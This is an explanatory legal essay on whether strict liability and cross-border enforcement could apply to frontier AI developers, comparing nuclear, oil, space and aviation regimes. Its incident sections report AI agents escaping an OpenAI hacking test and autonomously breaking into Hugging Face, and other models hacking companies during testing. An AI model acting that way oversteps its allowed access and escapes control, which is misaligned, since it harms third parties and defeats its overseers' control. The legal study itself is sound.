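# Strict liability and cross-border enforcement against AI developers

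## Basic ideas of strict liability and jurisdiction

Strict liability is a legal rule that makes a party pay for harm it caused even if it took all reasonable care to prevent it. Courts and legislatures have long applied it to activities such as blasting, nuclear power and the carriage of oil by sea. Lawyers now debate whether it should also cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The debate gained a concrete case in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own) got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

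The usefulness of such a rule depends on whether strict liability can apply to this kind of harm and whether anyone can enforce it when the developer and the victim are in different countries.

### Negligence, strict liability and absolute liability

A contractor blasts rock for a foundation. He hires a licensed blaster, uses the smallest charge that will break the rock, covers the rock with heavy mats and warns everyone on the street. The blast still breaks the windows of the house next door, and someone has to pay to replace them.

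Under negligence, the neighbour bears the loss. Negligence is liability that depends on proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and this contractor took reasonable care. To win, the neighbour would have to name a precaution that a reasonable contractor would have taken and this one skipped. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes how US courts assess reasonable care in tort law, the body of law under which injured people sue for compensation. They treat a breach of a safety statute, or of the industry's own standards, as strong evidence of carelessness. Compliance with regulations helps a defendant but usually does not settle the case.

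Under strict liability, a contractor whose blasting breaks a neighbour's windows must pay for them even if it was careful. The neighbour has to prove only that the blast broke the windows and how much they cost. New York's highest court adopted this rule for damage from blasting shock waves in *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969), where a tunnel contractor's dynamite had wrecked a Brooklyn garage and nobody had proved that the contractor was careless. Blasting is the standard example of what US law calls an abnormally dangerous activity, one that carries serious risks even when done with reasonable care.

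Strict liability normally leaves the defendant some defences. A blasting contractor, for example, may avoid liability or pay less if a saboteur or an earthquake set off the charge, or if the neighbour knowingly brought the damage on himself. Absolute liability removes such defences. In 1986, after a gas leak at a Delhi factory, the Supreme Court of India held companies in hazardous industries liable without the traditional exceptions. Some treaties and statutes use the term "absolute" liability but still list exceptions, so a drafter should check which defences are available before relying on the term.

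The economic argument for holding even a careful contractor liable is that it can change whether he blasts at all. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that blasting saves him $2,500 compared with digging by machine. Proper precautions cost $1,000 and reduce the expected damage next door from $6,000 to $2,000. Under negligence, he takes the precautions, blasts and keeps $1,500 of the saving, while the neighbours bear the $2,000 of expected damage. Under strict liability, he would take the same precautions if he blasted, but the precautions and damage together would cost him $3,000. That is more than blasting saves, so he digs by machine.

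The same numbers illustrate the main objection to strict liability. The $2,500 is only the contractor's saving, and the town may gain far more from an early finish. In that case, strict liability stops a blast that was worth its cost. A developer is in a similar position if its models benefit many people who pay it little or nothing. Ramakrishnan discusses these "externalized benefits" in relation to strict liability in a law review article on liability for foundation models. Supporters can answer that strangers to the developer also bear much of the risk, and that a negligence rule never charges the developer for harm that remains after reasonable care. The weight each argument deserves depends on the size of that remaining harm, which nobody has measured well for frontier AI.

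Strict liability also leaves much of the victim's burden in place. It excuses victims from proving fault, but that does not help them if they cannot identify the defendant. The neighbour heard the blast, but as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, someone whose bank password a thief has stolen with the help of an AI system may never find out that AI played a part, or which model it was.

### The Hugging Face incident

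Hugging Face runs a public platform where people publish AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It had reported the intrusion to the police and did not know which model the agents used.

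The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. This detail comes from OpenAI's later technical report, which Forlini (2026) summarises, along with the rest of the chronology, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on July 19. On July 20, about a week after the attack peaked between July 11 and July 13, the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It went public on July 21.

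OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype, which it had been testing internally for hacking ability. No human had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI later added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, two of them only to read data.

Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ because they use different starting points. Forlini dates the start of the main attack to July 8, with related activity going back to May. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) dates the hacking from July 9 to July 13 and counts more than 17,600 separate actions. California's lawsuit against OpenAI uses a figure of about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over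 Alleged Safety Failures*. That figure covers only the attack on Hugging Face itself.

The number of attackers needs similar care. Some reports speak of two agents, but that is a count of models. Each model ran as many separate agents at once. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. (The headline of the Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) turns this into "over 700"; the summary beneath it has "around 700".)

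The harm was modest. Nobody was hurt, but Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The limited harm also makes a legal claim harder. Tort law's general duty of care concerns injury to people and their property, such as windows broken by blasting, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that the duties covering other kinds of injury are more limited. A plaintiff would have to argue that copied data and a week of clean-up work count as the right sort of damage before the question of fault arose.

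On the question of fault, the incident closely resembles a hypothetical that those three writers had devised two years earlier. In it, a company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm to assess the model's abilities, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages machines worldwide. The writers thought the company would plausibly be liable for ordinary negligence. OpenAI has since conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Courts don't judge negligence by hindsight, but a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly cite this concession.

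Hugging Face might not need strict liability. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts can often infer fault from the circumstances, as they could if a self-driving car ran a red light, without examining the model's inner workings. Critics of strict liability can fairly argue that if ordinary negligence already covers the bad cases, the stricter rule adds only those in which the developer did nothing wrong. But negligence can be hard to prove in practice. Almost everything known about OpenAI's monitoring came from OpenAI or from investigators to whom it gave the records. If a developer published less, its victim would have to prove carelessness with little knowledge of what happened inside the company.

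The incident was not unique. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies and that a Meta model breached another during security testing. It also mentions a California statute, Assembly Bill 316, that stops defendants from escaping liability by pleading that the AI acted autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, including negligence where that is the standard.

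### Damages, penalties and punishment

"Liable" can mean several things in practice, and who brings the case makes a large difference.

Damages are money that a court orders the defendant to pay to the victim. For example, the neighbour sues the contractor and receives the price of the windows. This is a civil case, and in the United States the plaintiff wins by showing that the claim is more likely true than not. Strict liability, in its usual sense, applies to civil claims for damages like this one.

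A government can also act, whether or not any victim sues. It may ask a court for a civil penalty, which is paid to the government and does not compensate victims, or for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. Some laws also let it claim disgorgement, the surrender of profits made through the wrongdoing. This is called civil enforcement, and in the United States a state attorney general usually brings the case before a judge. Where a regulator can impose the fine itself, as data protection authorities in the European Union do, the enforcement is administrative, and a court becomes involved only if the company appeals.

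Criminal punishment is the third consequence, and by far the hardest to impose. Only the state can prosecute, it must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and for serious crimes it must normally prove mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* points out that the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, takes much the same view of the basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990. The firm sees a possible gap in the law, because it is unclear whether, and when, releasing a dangerous system negligently or recklessly should be a crime.

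One lawsuit can ask for several of these things together. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, and according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state pleaded both negligence and strict liability. It asked for damages, an injunction, disgorgement and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The total penalty would therefore depend on how the court counts violations. If a court treated each of 700 agents, or each of 17,600 actions, as a violation, the total would be much larger than the penalty for one break-in.

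### Developer, deployer and user

Unlike a blast, which one party obviously causes, harm from an AI system usually involves several parties. The developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a product or service for others, and a user gives it instructions. Other parties include chip makers, cloud companies that rent out computers, firms that supply tools for agents, and fine-tuners, who train an existing model further for their own purposes. Any of them might have been the one who could have prevented a given harm. Lior thinks frontier developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, while companies that host or deploy a model should share it when their choices contributed to the harm. Under joint and several liability, a victim could collect the whole loss from any one responsible party, which would then have to recover the others' shares from them.

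In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI alone had trained the models, ran them on its own systems and set their task. A coalition of 15 states has alleged that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, but OpenAI says this was an internal evaluation of a prototype never meant for release. The difference matters because courts, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, typically decline to impose strict liability on the maker of a dangerous object once the object has left its control. These models were still under OpenAI's control, or were supposed to be, so an internal test gone wrong suits strict liability better than harm from a product already on the market.

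A developer that offers a model only through its own servers stays connected to its use after release, because it can see requests, refuse some of them and cut off a customer. When Hugging Face was cleaning up after an attack, it first sent the attack records to commercial models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The trained parameters of an open-weight model are published, so anyone can run and alter it beyond the developer's control. Hugging Face had a proper purpose, but a criminal could have made the same switch, and no provider could have refused the requests.

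Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor, correct or withdraw the model, and any user can fine-tune it to remove the safeguards. Misuse also becomes harder to trace. OpenAI traced the July attack to itself because the agents had run on its systems and left records there. If strangers had run an open-weight model on rented computers, its developer would have had no such records, and Hugging Face might still not know whom to sue. The developer does control the decision to publish, so a plaintiff could argue that it was negligent to release the model without testing how criminals might use it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think some courts would hear such a claim if the misuse was foreseeable.

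### Jurisdiction to prescribe, adjudicate and enforce

The contractor and his neighbour are subject to the same law and courts, but an AI developer and the person its model harms often are not. Suppose a company trains a model in country A and runs it on servers in country B, and the model harms a person in country C.

Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's power to make laws governing certain conduct. Country C can claim it because the harm happened there, country A because the company and its training work are there, and country B because the servers are there. All three may legislate at once and adopt different rules. Country A might require proof of negligence, for example, while country C imposes strict liability. When country C applies its statute to the training done in country A, the statute is extraterritorial, meaning that it applies to conduct outside the territory of the state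 that made it. Passing such a statute is easy, but difficulties arise afterwards.

Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to try a defendant. A court in C will want some connection between the developer and C, and a developer that never offered its model there may dispute that it has any. The developer is based in A, so the victim could sue there. The developer might then invoke forum non conveniens, a doctrine by which a court that has jurisdiction declines a case because a foreign court is clearly more suitable. The logs of what the model did may well be in B, even though a trial there may be unlikely.

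Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience by seizing money, shutting down a server or arresting someone. It stops at the border unless the other state agrees. If the victim wins in C but the developer owns nothing there, the victim must ask a court in A for recognition, meaning that it accepts the foreign judgment and allows its enforcement locally. Courts fairly often recognize foreign judgments for damages but have traditionally refused to enforce another state's fines and penalties. A prosecutor in C would need extradition, for which states generally require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct is a crime in both countries. If C made it a crime to recklessly let a dangerous model loose, and A punished only intentional hacking, A could refuse to extradite anyone.

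OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the July break-in raises few of these problems. According to IBTimes UK, California claims in its complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. No court has yet ruled on that claim, but if it is true, it does raise these problems, with the United States as country A and Australia as country C. Australia could write a strict liability statute for such intrusions, and an Australian judge might hear a case under it. But OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so a Californian judge can order the company to change how it tests its models and punish it if it refuses. To enforce the same order, an Australian judge would probably need either OpenAI assets in Australia or the help of an American court.

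## How strict liability works for nuclear plants, oil tankers, spacecraft and aircraft

Governments used treaties and statutes to settle many of these cross-border questions in advance for nuclear power, oil shipping, spaceflight and air travel. The rules cover what triggers liability, who pays, which defences remain, whether liability is capped, who guarantees the money and which court hears the claim.

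These regimes are stricter than negligence, but they also limit victims' claims. Most make a single defendant liable, and several cap what that defendant owes. In return, victims usually get a defendant with the funds to pay. How well this works for victims depends mostly on the size of the accident.

### Nuclear power in the United States

American utilities largely refused to build commercial reactors without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now requires two layers of cover for every large reactor. Under *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations, as it stood in August 2026, the first layer is $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that, owners pay an equal share of the rest for every large reactor in the country, up to $158,026,000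 per reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident.

Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage to the public. The site's own policy pays $500 million. Reactor owners split the other $4.5 billion equally across 95 reactors, or about $47 million per reactor (the reactor count is from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*). A company that owns ten reactors and had nothing to do with the accident pays $474 million. It can spread this over two years, because payments are capped at $24,714,000 per reactor per year.

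At its maximum, the second layer raises about $15 billion. If claims look likely to exceed both layers, a court can add a 5% surcharge, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Collecting the full amount would take more than six years at the annual limit.

Owners must show every year that they could pay their share, for example with a letter of credit or a certified statement of their cash flow. If an owner fails to pay, the Commission can pay on the owner's behalf, take a lien on the owner's property and suspend the owner's licence. It has these powers because nobody may run a reactor without a licence.

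The Act imposes strict liability on reactor operators less broadly than *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) suggests. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, operators give up the defence that they were not at fault only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a serious release of radiation that the Commission has formally declared to be one. The Commission has never made such a declaration. After smaller accidents, the law of the state where the accident happened decides whether the victim must prove negligence. Even after an extraordinary occurrence, the operator can still argue that a victim failed to limit his own losses or caused the accident on purpose.

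All claims can go to the federal court in the district where the accident happened. A victim may sue a supplier as well as the reactor owner, but the same cover pays claims against both. Lawyers call this economic channelling, because the money comes from one source even though several parties may be legally liable.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families later returned unused money. More than 600 individuals and families received lost wages, and a settlement covered residents' economic losses. The Commission puts the total at about $71 million, including litigation costs. Roughly 2,000 people blamed illnesses on the accident, but they still had to prove causation, even though money for claims was guaranteed. Federal courts rejected their claims because they could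 not show that they had received a large enough dose of radiation. The last of the litigation ended in 2003.

No American accident has reached the second layer. If one exceeded both layers, Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims, and the Act does not specify a source of funds. Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners never insure against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get an assured fund and are probably paid sooner than in ordinary litigation. Both are right, because the fund is generous for an accident like Three Mile Island but could be far too small for one like Fukushima.

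Only reactors of at least 100 megawatts belong to the Act's second layer, so a plant with several smaller reactors can stay outside it. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of NuScale's design for a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors. A single policy of up to $74 million would cover all six, and the federal government would pay further damages up to a total of $560 million. A legislature that defined frontier developers by training compute would face the same problem with models just below the threshold.

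### The Paris and Vienna conventions

European governments also worried that radiation could cross a border within hours. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official commentary on the main Western European treaty, they thought ordinary tort law unsuitable because several companies might have contributed to an accident, and victims would struggle to prove which was legally responsible.

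The Paris Convention of 1960 makes the operator of a nuclear installation solely liable for the damage a nuclear incident causes, a rule known as legal channelling. Under the current text, published in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), a victim has to prove only that an incident at the installation, or involving material from it, caused the damage. The victim cannot sue the company that built the reactor, even if its bad welding caused the accident. The operator can recover its money only from an individual who meant to cause the damage, or from the builder if their contract allows it.

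Holding only the operator liable can let a careless supplier escape liability. However, the drafters thought operators were in the best position to keep their plants safe, and an operator can inspect the welding or insist on a contract that makes the builder pay. This works less well when the supplier knows much more than the operator, and an AI developer usually knows much more about its model than a company that deploys it.

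Nuclear operators have very few defences. The earlier version of the convention, reproduced in the OECD's *Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2018), excused them from liability for damage directly due to war, insurrection or, unless national law provided otherwise, an exceptional natural disaster. A 2004 amendment, in force since January 2022, removed the exception for natural disasters.

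The same amendment, set out in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Protocol to Amend the Paris Convention on Nuclear Third Party Liability*, raised the liability amounts. Each country must now make its operators liable for at least €700 million, backed by matching insurance or other security, although it may set a lower figure for low-risk sites. A supplementary treaty adds public money. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights* describes this as up to €1.5 billion on top of the operator's share, but the treaty text published by the UK government (2015) makes €1.5 billion the total, including the operator's share. Countries can exceed the minimum, and Britain is raising its operators' limit from £140 million to €1.2 billion over several years, according to the UK government's *Ratification of the UK's nuclear third party liability regime* (2022).

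Normally, only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims, and the other member countries must enforce those courts' judgments. A victim abroad therefore has to sue in the operator's country, which is inconvenient, but the operator's assets are usually there. The Vienna Convention of 1963, which has members in many other parts of the world, follows the same principles.

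These rules bind only the countries that join the conventions, as WNTI's *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026) points out. The Soviet Union belonged to neither when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. Fallout damaged farming across Europe, but no foreign government ever brought a formal claim.

### Fukushima and the limits of required cover

Japan was also not a party to the conventions when a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Japanese law made the operator, TEPCO, strictly and exclusively liable, with no cap. The law contained an exception for exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government considered that the exception did not apply.

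The law required ¥120 billion of financial cover for the site. TEPCO has since paid well over ¥10 trillion in compensation, more than eighty times the required cover. The Congressional Research Service, relying on media reports, puts the damage to the public at over $90 billion.

TEPCO was one of the largest utilities in the world, but it could not have paid this on its own. In 2011 Japan created a public body to fund it, financed at first by government bonds. TEPCO and the other nuclear operators repay the money through annual contributions, so Japan in effect set up its own retrospective premiums after the accident. The state took control of TEPCO in 2012.

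TEPCO's liability was unlimited, but the company could not pay without limit. The victims received their money because the government decided to keep TEPCO in business. After an American accident on this scale, the government would also have to step in, and sooner, because liability is capped. The Congressional Research Service estimates a limit of $47.8 billion for a similar accident at three American reactors, counting the second layer once for each reactor. If a court treated the three releases as a single incident, the limit would fall to about $16.3 billion.

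### Oil spills

The tanker *Torrey Canyon* hit a reef off Cornwall in March 1967 and polluted the coasts of England and France. The ship flew the Liberian flag, and an American oil company had chartered it. The owner asked a court in New York to limit its liability to the value of what remained of the ship, a single lifeboat worth $50. British officials were able to pursue the owner by arresting a sister ship in Singapore. Britain and France eventually settled for a total of £3 million.

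Governments adopted the Civil Liability Convention two years later, and most shipping nations now follow its 1992 version. The convention makes the registered owner of a tanker strictly liable for oil pollution. The owner escapes liability only if the cause was war, an exceptional and irresistible natural event, deliberate damage by an outsider, or a government's failure to maintain lights and other navigational aids. A victim's carelessness can also reduce the claim.

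The cap on a tanker owner's liability depends on the ship's size and ranges from 4.51 million to 89.77 million special drawing rights (SDR), a unit defined by the International Monetary Fund and worth roughly $1.40. An owner loses the cap if it caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that such damage would probably result. Tankers carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must carry an insurance certificate, which port officials can check, and victims can sue the insurer directly.

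If the shipowner's money runs out, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) pay the difference. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance them. The 1992 Fund brings the total available to 203 million SDR per spill, and a supplementary fund raises it to 750 million SDR in the countries that have joined it. The oil industry, which profits from the trade, therefore bears part of the cost of a spill even if it doesn't own the ship.

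Victims of an oil spill sue where the pollution happened, and other member countries must recognise the judgment. A French fisherman can sue a foreign shipowner in France, whereas a French farmer harmed by a foreign reactor would usually have to sue abroad. The oil rule would be much more useful to AI victims.

The United States never joined this system. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska. The Act covers both ships and offshore wells, and it makes those responsible strictly liable for clean-up and damages. They can avoid liability if the sole cause was an act of God, an act of war or, in some circumstances, a third party. Victims normally claim from the responsible company first and can then go to court or to a federal trust fund, which the oil industry finances through a tax.

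In April 2010, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 people and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. The Oil Pollution Act capped damages from an offshore well at $75 million but did not cap the cost of removing the oil. BP waived the cap and set up a $20 billion fund for claims. It might well have lost the cap anyway, because the cap doesn't apply after gross negligence or a breach of certain federal safety rules. A federal judge found BP grossly negligent in 2014.

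BP settled with the federal government and five states for $20.8 billion in 2016. Excluding the $5.5 billion civil penalty, to which the cap did not apply, the settlement was about two hundred times the cap. The law had not required any company to show that it could pay more than $150 million, so the victims were lucky that the well belonged mainly to BP and not to a small driller.

### Falling spacecraft

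Under the Liability Convention of 1972, governments pay for damage caused by spacecraft, including those of private companies. A country is liable if it launches an object, arranges for its launch, or provides the territory or the launch site. If several countries qualify, each is liable for the whole loss.

The convention imposes "absolute liability" on the launching country for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The launching country can reduce its liability if the claimant country, or someone it represents, caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. For collisions in space, the claimant must prove fault, presumably because both sides have accepted the risk. The treaty sets no cap on liability and does not require insurance.

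The victim's government presents the claim through diplomatic channels. If the two countries cannot agree within a year, either can ask for a three-member commission, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed that it will be. Victims may instead try an ordinary court.

The main test of strict liability for spacecraft came in January 1978, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris from its reactor across northern Canada. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed C$6,041,174.70. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability. This was about half of the claim and a fifth of the cost, even though the rule had no cap on liability and allowed almost no defences.

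One difficulty was that nobody had been hurt and the debris had fallen on largely empty land. The convention covers injury and damage to property, and it was debatable whether clean-up costs counted. A similar question would arise over Hugging Face's week of repairs.

State liability gives governments a reason to supervise their companies. The United States, for example, requires licensed launch companies to insure against claims by the public, up to $500 million. A treaty that made states liable for damage caused by their AI developers would give each developer's home country a direct financial interest in the developer's safety practices, but that country would have to agree in advance to pay for the damage.

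### Air travel

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 protected the young airline industry by limiting its liability. An airline was presumed liable for a passenger's injury or death on an international flight, but it could avoid liability by proving that it had taken all necessary measures to prevent the damage. Its liability was normally capped at 125,000 gold francs, or about $8,300. Later agreements raised the cap, and many airlines voluntarily waived it in the 1990s.

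The Montreal Convention of 1999 replaced this system with two tiers. The airline must pay proven losses up to 151,880 SDR per passenger, a little over $200,000, even if it did nothing wrong. This limit has applied since December 2024. The airline must also pay losses above the limit unless it proves that it was not negligent or that a third party was solely to blame.

Suppose a passenger dies in a crash and the family proves a loss of one million SDR. The airline owes the first 151,880 SDR even if it was not at fault. It also owes the other 848,120 SDR unless it can prove that it was not at fault, so there is no overall cap. The passenger's own negligence can reduce both amounts. Member countries must require their airlines to carry adequate insurance, but the convention does not set an amount.

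The family can choose between several courts, including those in the airline's home country and the destination country. It can often sue in the passenger's home country too, if the airline flies there.

This may be the most attractive compromise for critics of strict liability. Small losses are paid without an argument about fault, while a careful company can avoid paying for the largest ones. But the airline has to prove it was careful, which suits cases where the company holds all the records. The comparison is imperfect because passengers choose to fly and have a contract with the airline, whereas Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test. A separate treaty, the Rome Convention of 1952, covers people on the ground who are hit by foreign aircraft, but far fewer countries have joined it.

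### Conditions that made these regimes possible

Strict liability works better when there are few operators, as was true of reactors and, in 1972, of spacecraft. There are thousands of tankers, but it works for them because governments register them and can turn them away from ports. Only a small number of companies train frontier models, so a government could license or register them too. It would have much more trouble finding everyone who runs a modified open-weight model.

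The accidents were also visible, as the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill was, whereas AI's part in a fraud can stay hidden. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI, and replies to critics that the comparison is with civilian power, not weapons. That answers only part of the objection, because a reactor accident is a single event at a known place. Harm from AI may consist of many small incidents, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes about what counts as an "AI incident".

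Investigators could usually trace harm in these industries to its cause. They can match spilled oil to a ship and debris to a satellite, although tracing can fail, as it did with the illness claims after Three Mile Island. Harm from AI can be traced only where someone has kept records, as OpenAI had in July.

Finally, the industry often wanted a cap on its liability. Utilities would not build reactors without one, so Congress could demand insurance and shared premiums in return. Frontier developers have already built and sold their models without that protection, so a legislature has less to offer them. This could change if insurers withdrew or courts awarded very large damages. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a nuclear-style bargain for the most serious AI accidents, in which the developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, and insurance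 would be compulsory.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Who pays | Main defences | Cap | Guarantee of payment | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | Nuclear incident; no-fault rule only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" | Reactor owner, then all large reactors | Victim caused the accident on purpose or failed to limit losses; more defences in smaller accidents | About $16.3 billion | Insurance, retrospective premiums, Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Federal court where the accident happened |
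| Paris Convention | Damage from a nuclear incident | Operator only | War, insurrection | Set by each country, normally at least €700 million | Insurance or other security, then public funds | Normally the country of the accident |
| Civil Liability Convention and IOPC Funds | Oil pollution from a tanker | Shipowner, then oil receivers | War, exceptional natural event, sabotage, faulty navigational aids | Up to 89.77 million SDR for the owner; 203 or 750 million SDR with the funds | Insurance certificate and the funds | Country where the pollution happened |
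| Oil Pollution Act | Oil spill or a substantial threat of one | Owner or operator of the ship; holder of the drilling rights for an offshore well | Act of God, war, some acts of third parties | $75 million plus removal costs for an offshore well in 2010, since raised; lost after gross negligence | Proof of financial means and a federal trust fund | Mainly federal courts |
| Space Liability Convention | Damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight | Launching country | Gross negligence or intent on the claimant's side | None | The launching country itself | Diplomacy, then a claims commission |
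| Montreal Convention | Accident that injures or kills a passenger | Airline | Passenger's negligence; above the first tier, proof that the airline was not at fault | None overall; first tier ends at 151,880 SDR | Compulsory insurance | Choice of several countries |

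## Suing under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities

No treaty or fund like those for oil tankers and nuclear reactors covers AI, so a victim who wants strict liability usually has to ask a judge for it. In the United States, the main route is the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. Judges developed this rule and can extend it to a new activity without new legislation. No American court appears to have applied it to an AI developer yet.

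### From a flooded mine to the Restatements

In 1860, the Lancashire mill owner John Rylands hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded a coal mine that his neighbour, Thomas Fletcher, was working. Rylands himself had not been careless, but the House of Lords held him liable in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) because anyone who collects something on their land that is likely to do damage if it escapes must keep it in at their own risk. Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

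English judges have since kept the rule narrow. It protects landowners against extraordinary uses of neighbouring land and does not cover personal injury. Australia's High Court abolished the rule in 1994 and left such cases to negligence law. An Australian agency therefore could not rely on *Rylands* in Australian courts if an American model broke into its website.

American courts went the other way and applied the idea to dangerous activities in general. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises this case law in its Restatements, which become binding only where a court adopts them. Section 520 of the Second Restatement of Torts (1977) gives judges six factors to weigh, which Henson (2024) quotes in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*. In plainer words, they are:

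1. a high degree of risk to people, land or belongings;
2. the likelihood that any harm will be great;
3. the inability to eliminate the risk through reasonable care;
4. the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
5. the unsuitability of the place;
6. the extent to which the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.

The judge, not the jury, decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. A plaintiff does not have to show all six factors, although one is rarely enough. A small chance of harm can suffice if the harm would be enormous, and the official commentary gives a nuclear explosion as an example.

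Section 20 of the Third Restatement reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's location and value are no longer part of the test. Many state courts still use the six factors, so a plaintiff's lawyer has to check which version applies.

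Under either version, the defendant is strictly liable only for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In a 1954 Washington case, blasting more than two miles away frightened mother mink on a fur farm into killing their young. The court refused to impose strict liability because blasting is considered dangerous for its flying rock and shock waves, and this was a different kind of harm.

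### Why a chemical spill did not qualify

In January 1979, the chemical company American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, into a leased tank car in Louisiana and sent it by rail towards New Jersey. The car leaked in a yard near Chicago that belonged to a small railroad, the Indiana Harbor Belt. State officials ordered the railroad to clean up the spill, which cost it almost $1 million. The railroad sued Cyanamid for negligence and strict liability, and the trial judge ruled for the railroad on strict liability without a trial.

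The federal appeals court in Chicago reversed that judgment in *Indiana Harbor Belt v American Cyanamid* (1990). Judge Richard Posner treated negligence as the normal rule and found no reason to depart from it, because acrylonitrile does not eat through a properly maintained valve. The car had leaked because somebody was careless, and a negligence claim could deal with that. The railroad went back to the trial court with only its negligence claim.

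Posner thought strict liability was useful when care cannot prevent an accident but the defendant could avoid it by moving the activity or doing less of it. He doubted that this would help with rail freight, because the main lines run through cities and a detour could mean a longer journey over worse track. He also held that only an activity, not a substance, can be abnormally dangerous in law. By the same reasoning, proving that AI is dangerous is not enough. The plaintiff has to name the activity, and her choice may decide the case.

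Posner contrasted the spill with a 1972 case in which petrol from a runaway tanker trailer exploded and killed a young driver. Such an explosion can destroy the evidence of what went wrong, which is one reason to excuse the victim's family from proving carelessness. A developer's records usually survive an AI incident, but the developer holds them. A judge could treat the victim's lack of access like destroyed evidence and excuse the victim from proving carelessness, or could simply order the developer to produce the records.

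### Testing a model that can hack

Internal training and testing of a model with strong hacking skills, as in OpenAI's July test, is probably the activity most likely to count as abnormally dangerous. Only a few companies do it, so the common-usage factor is not an obstacle. The possible harm is serious, since an agent that can break into Hugging Face might also break into a hospital's systems. The factor about place is harder to apply because the servers' physical location hardly matters. The closest equivalent is probably network access, since an isolated machine is a more suitable place for such a model than one with a route to the internet.

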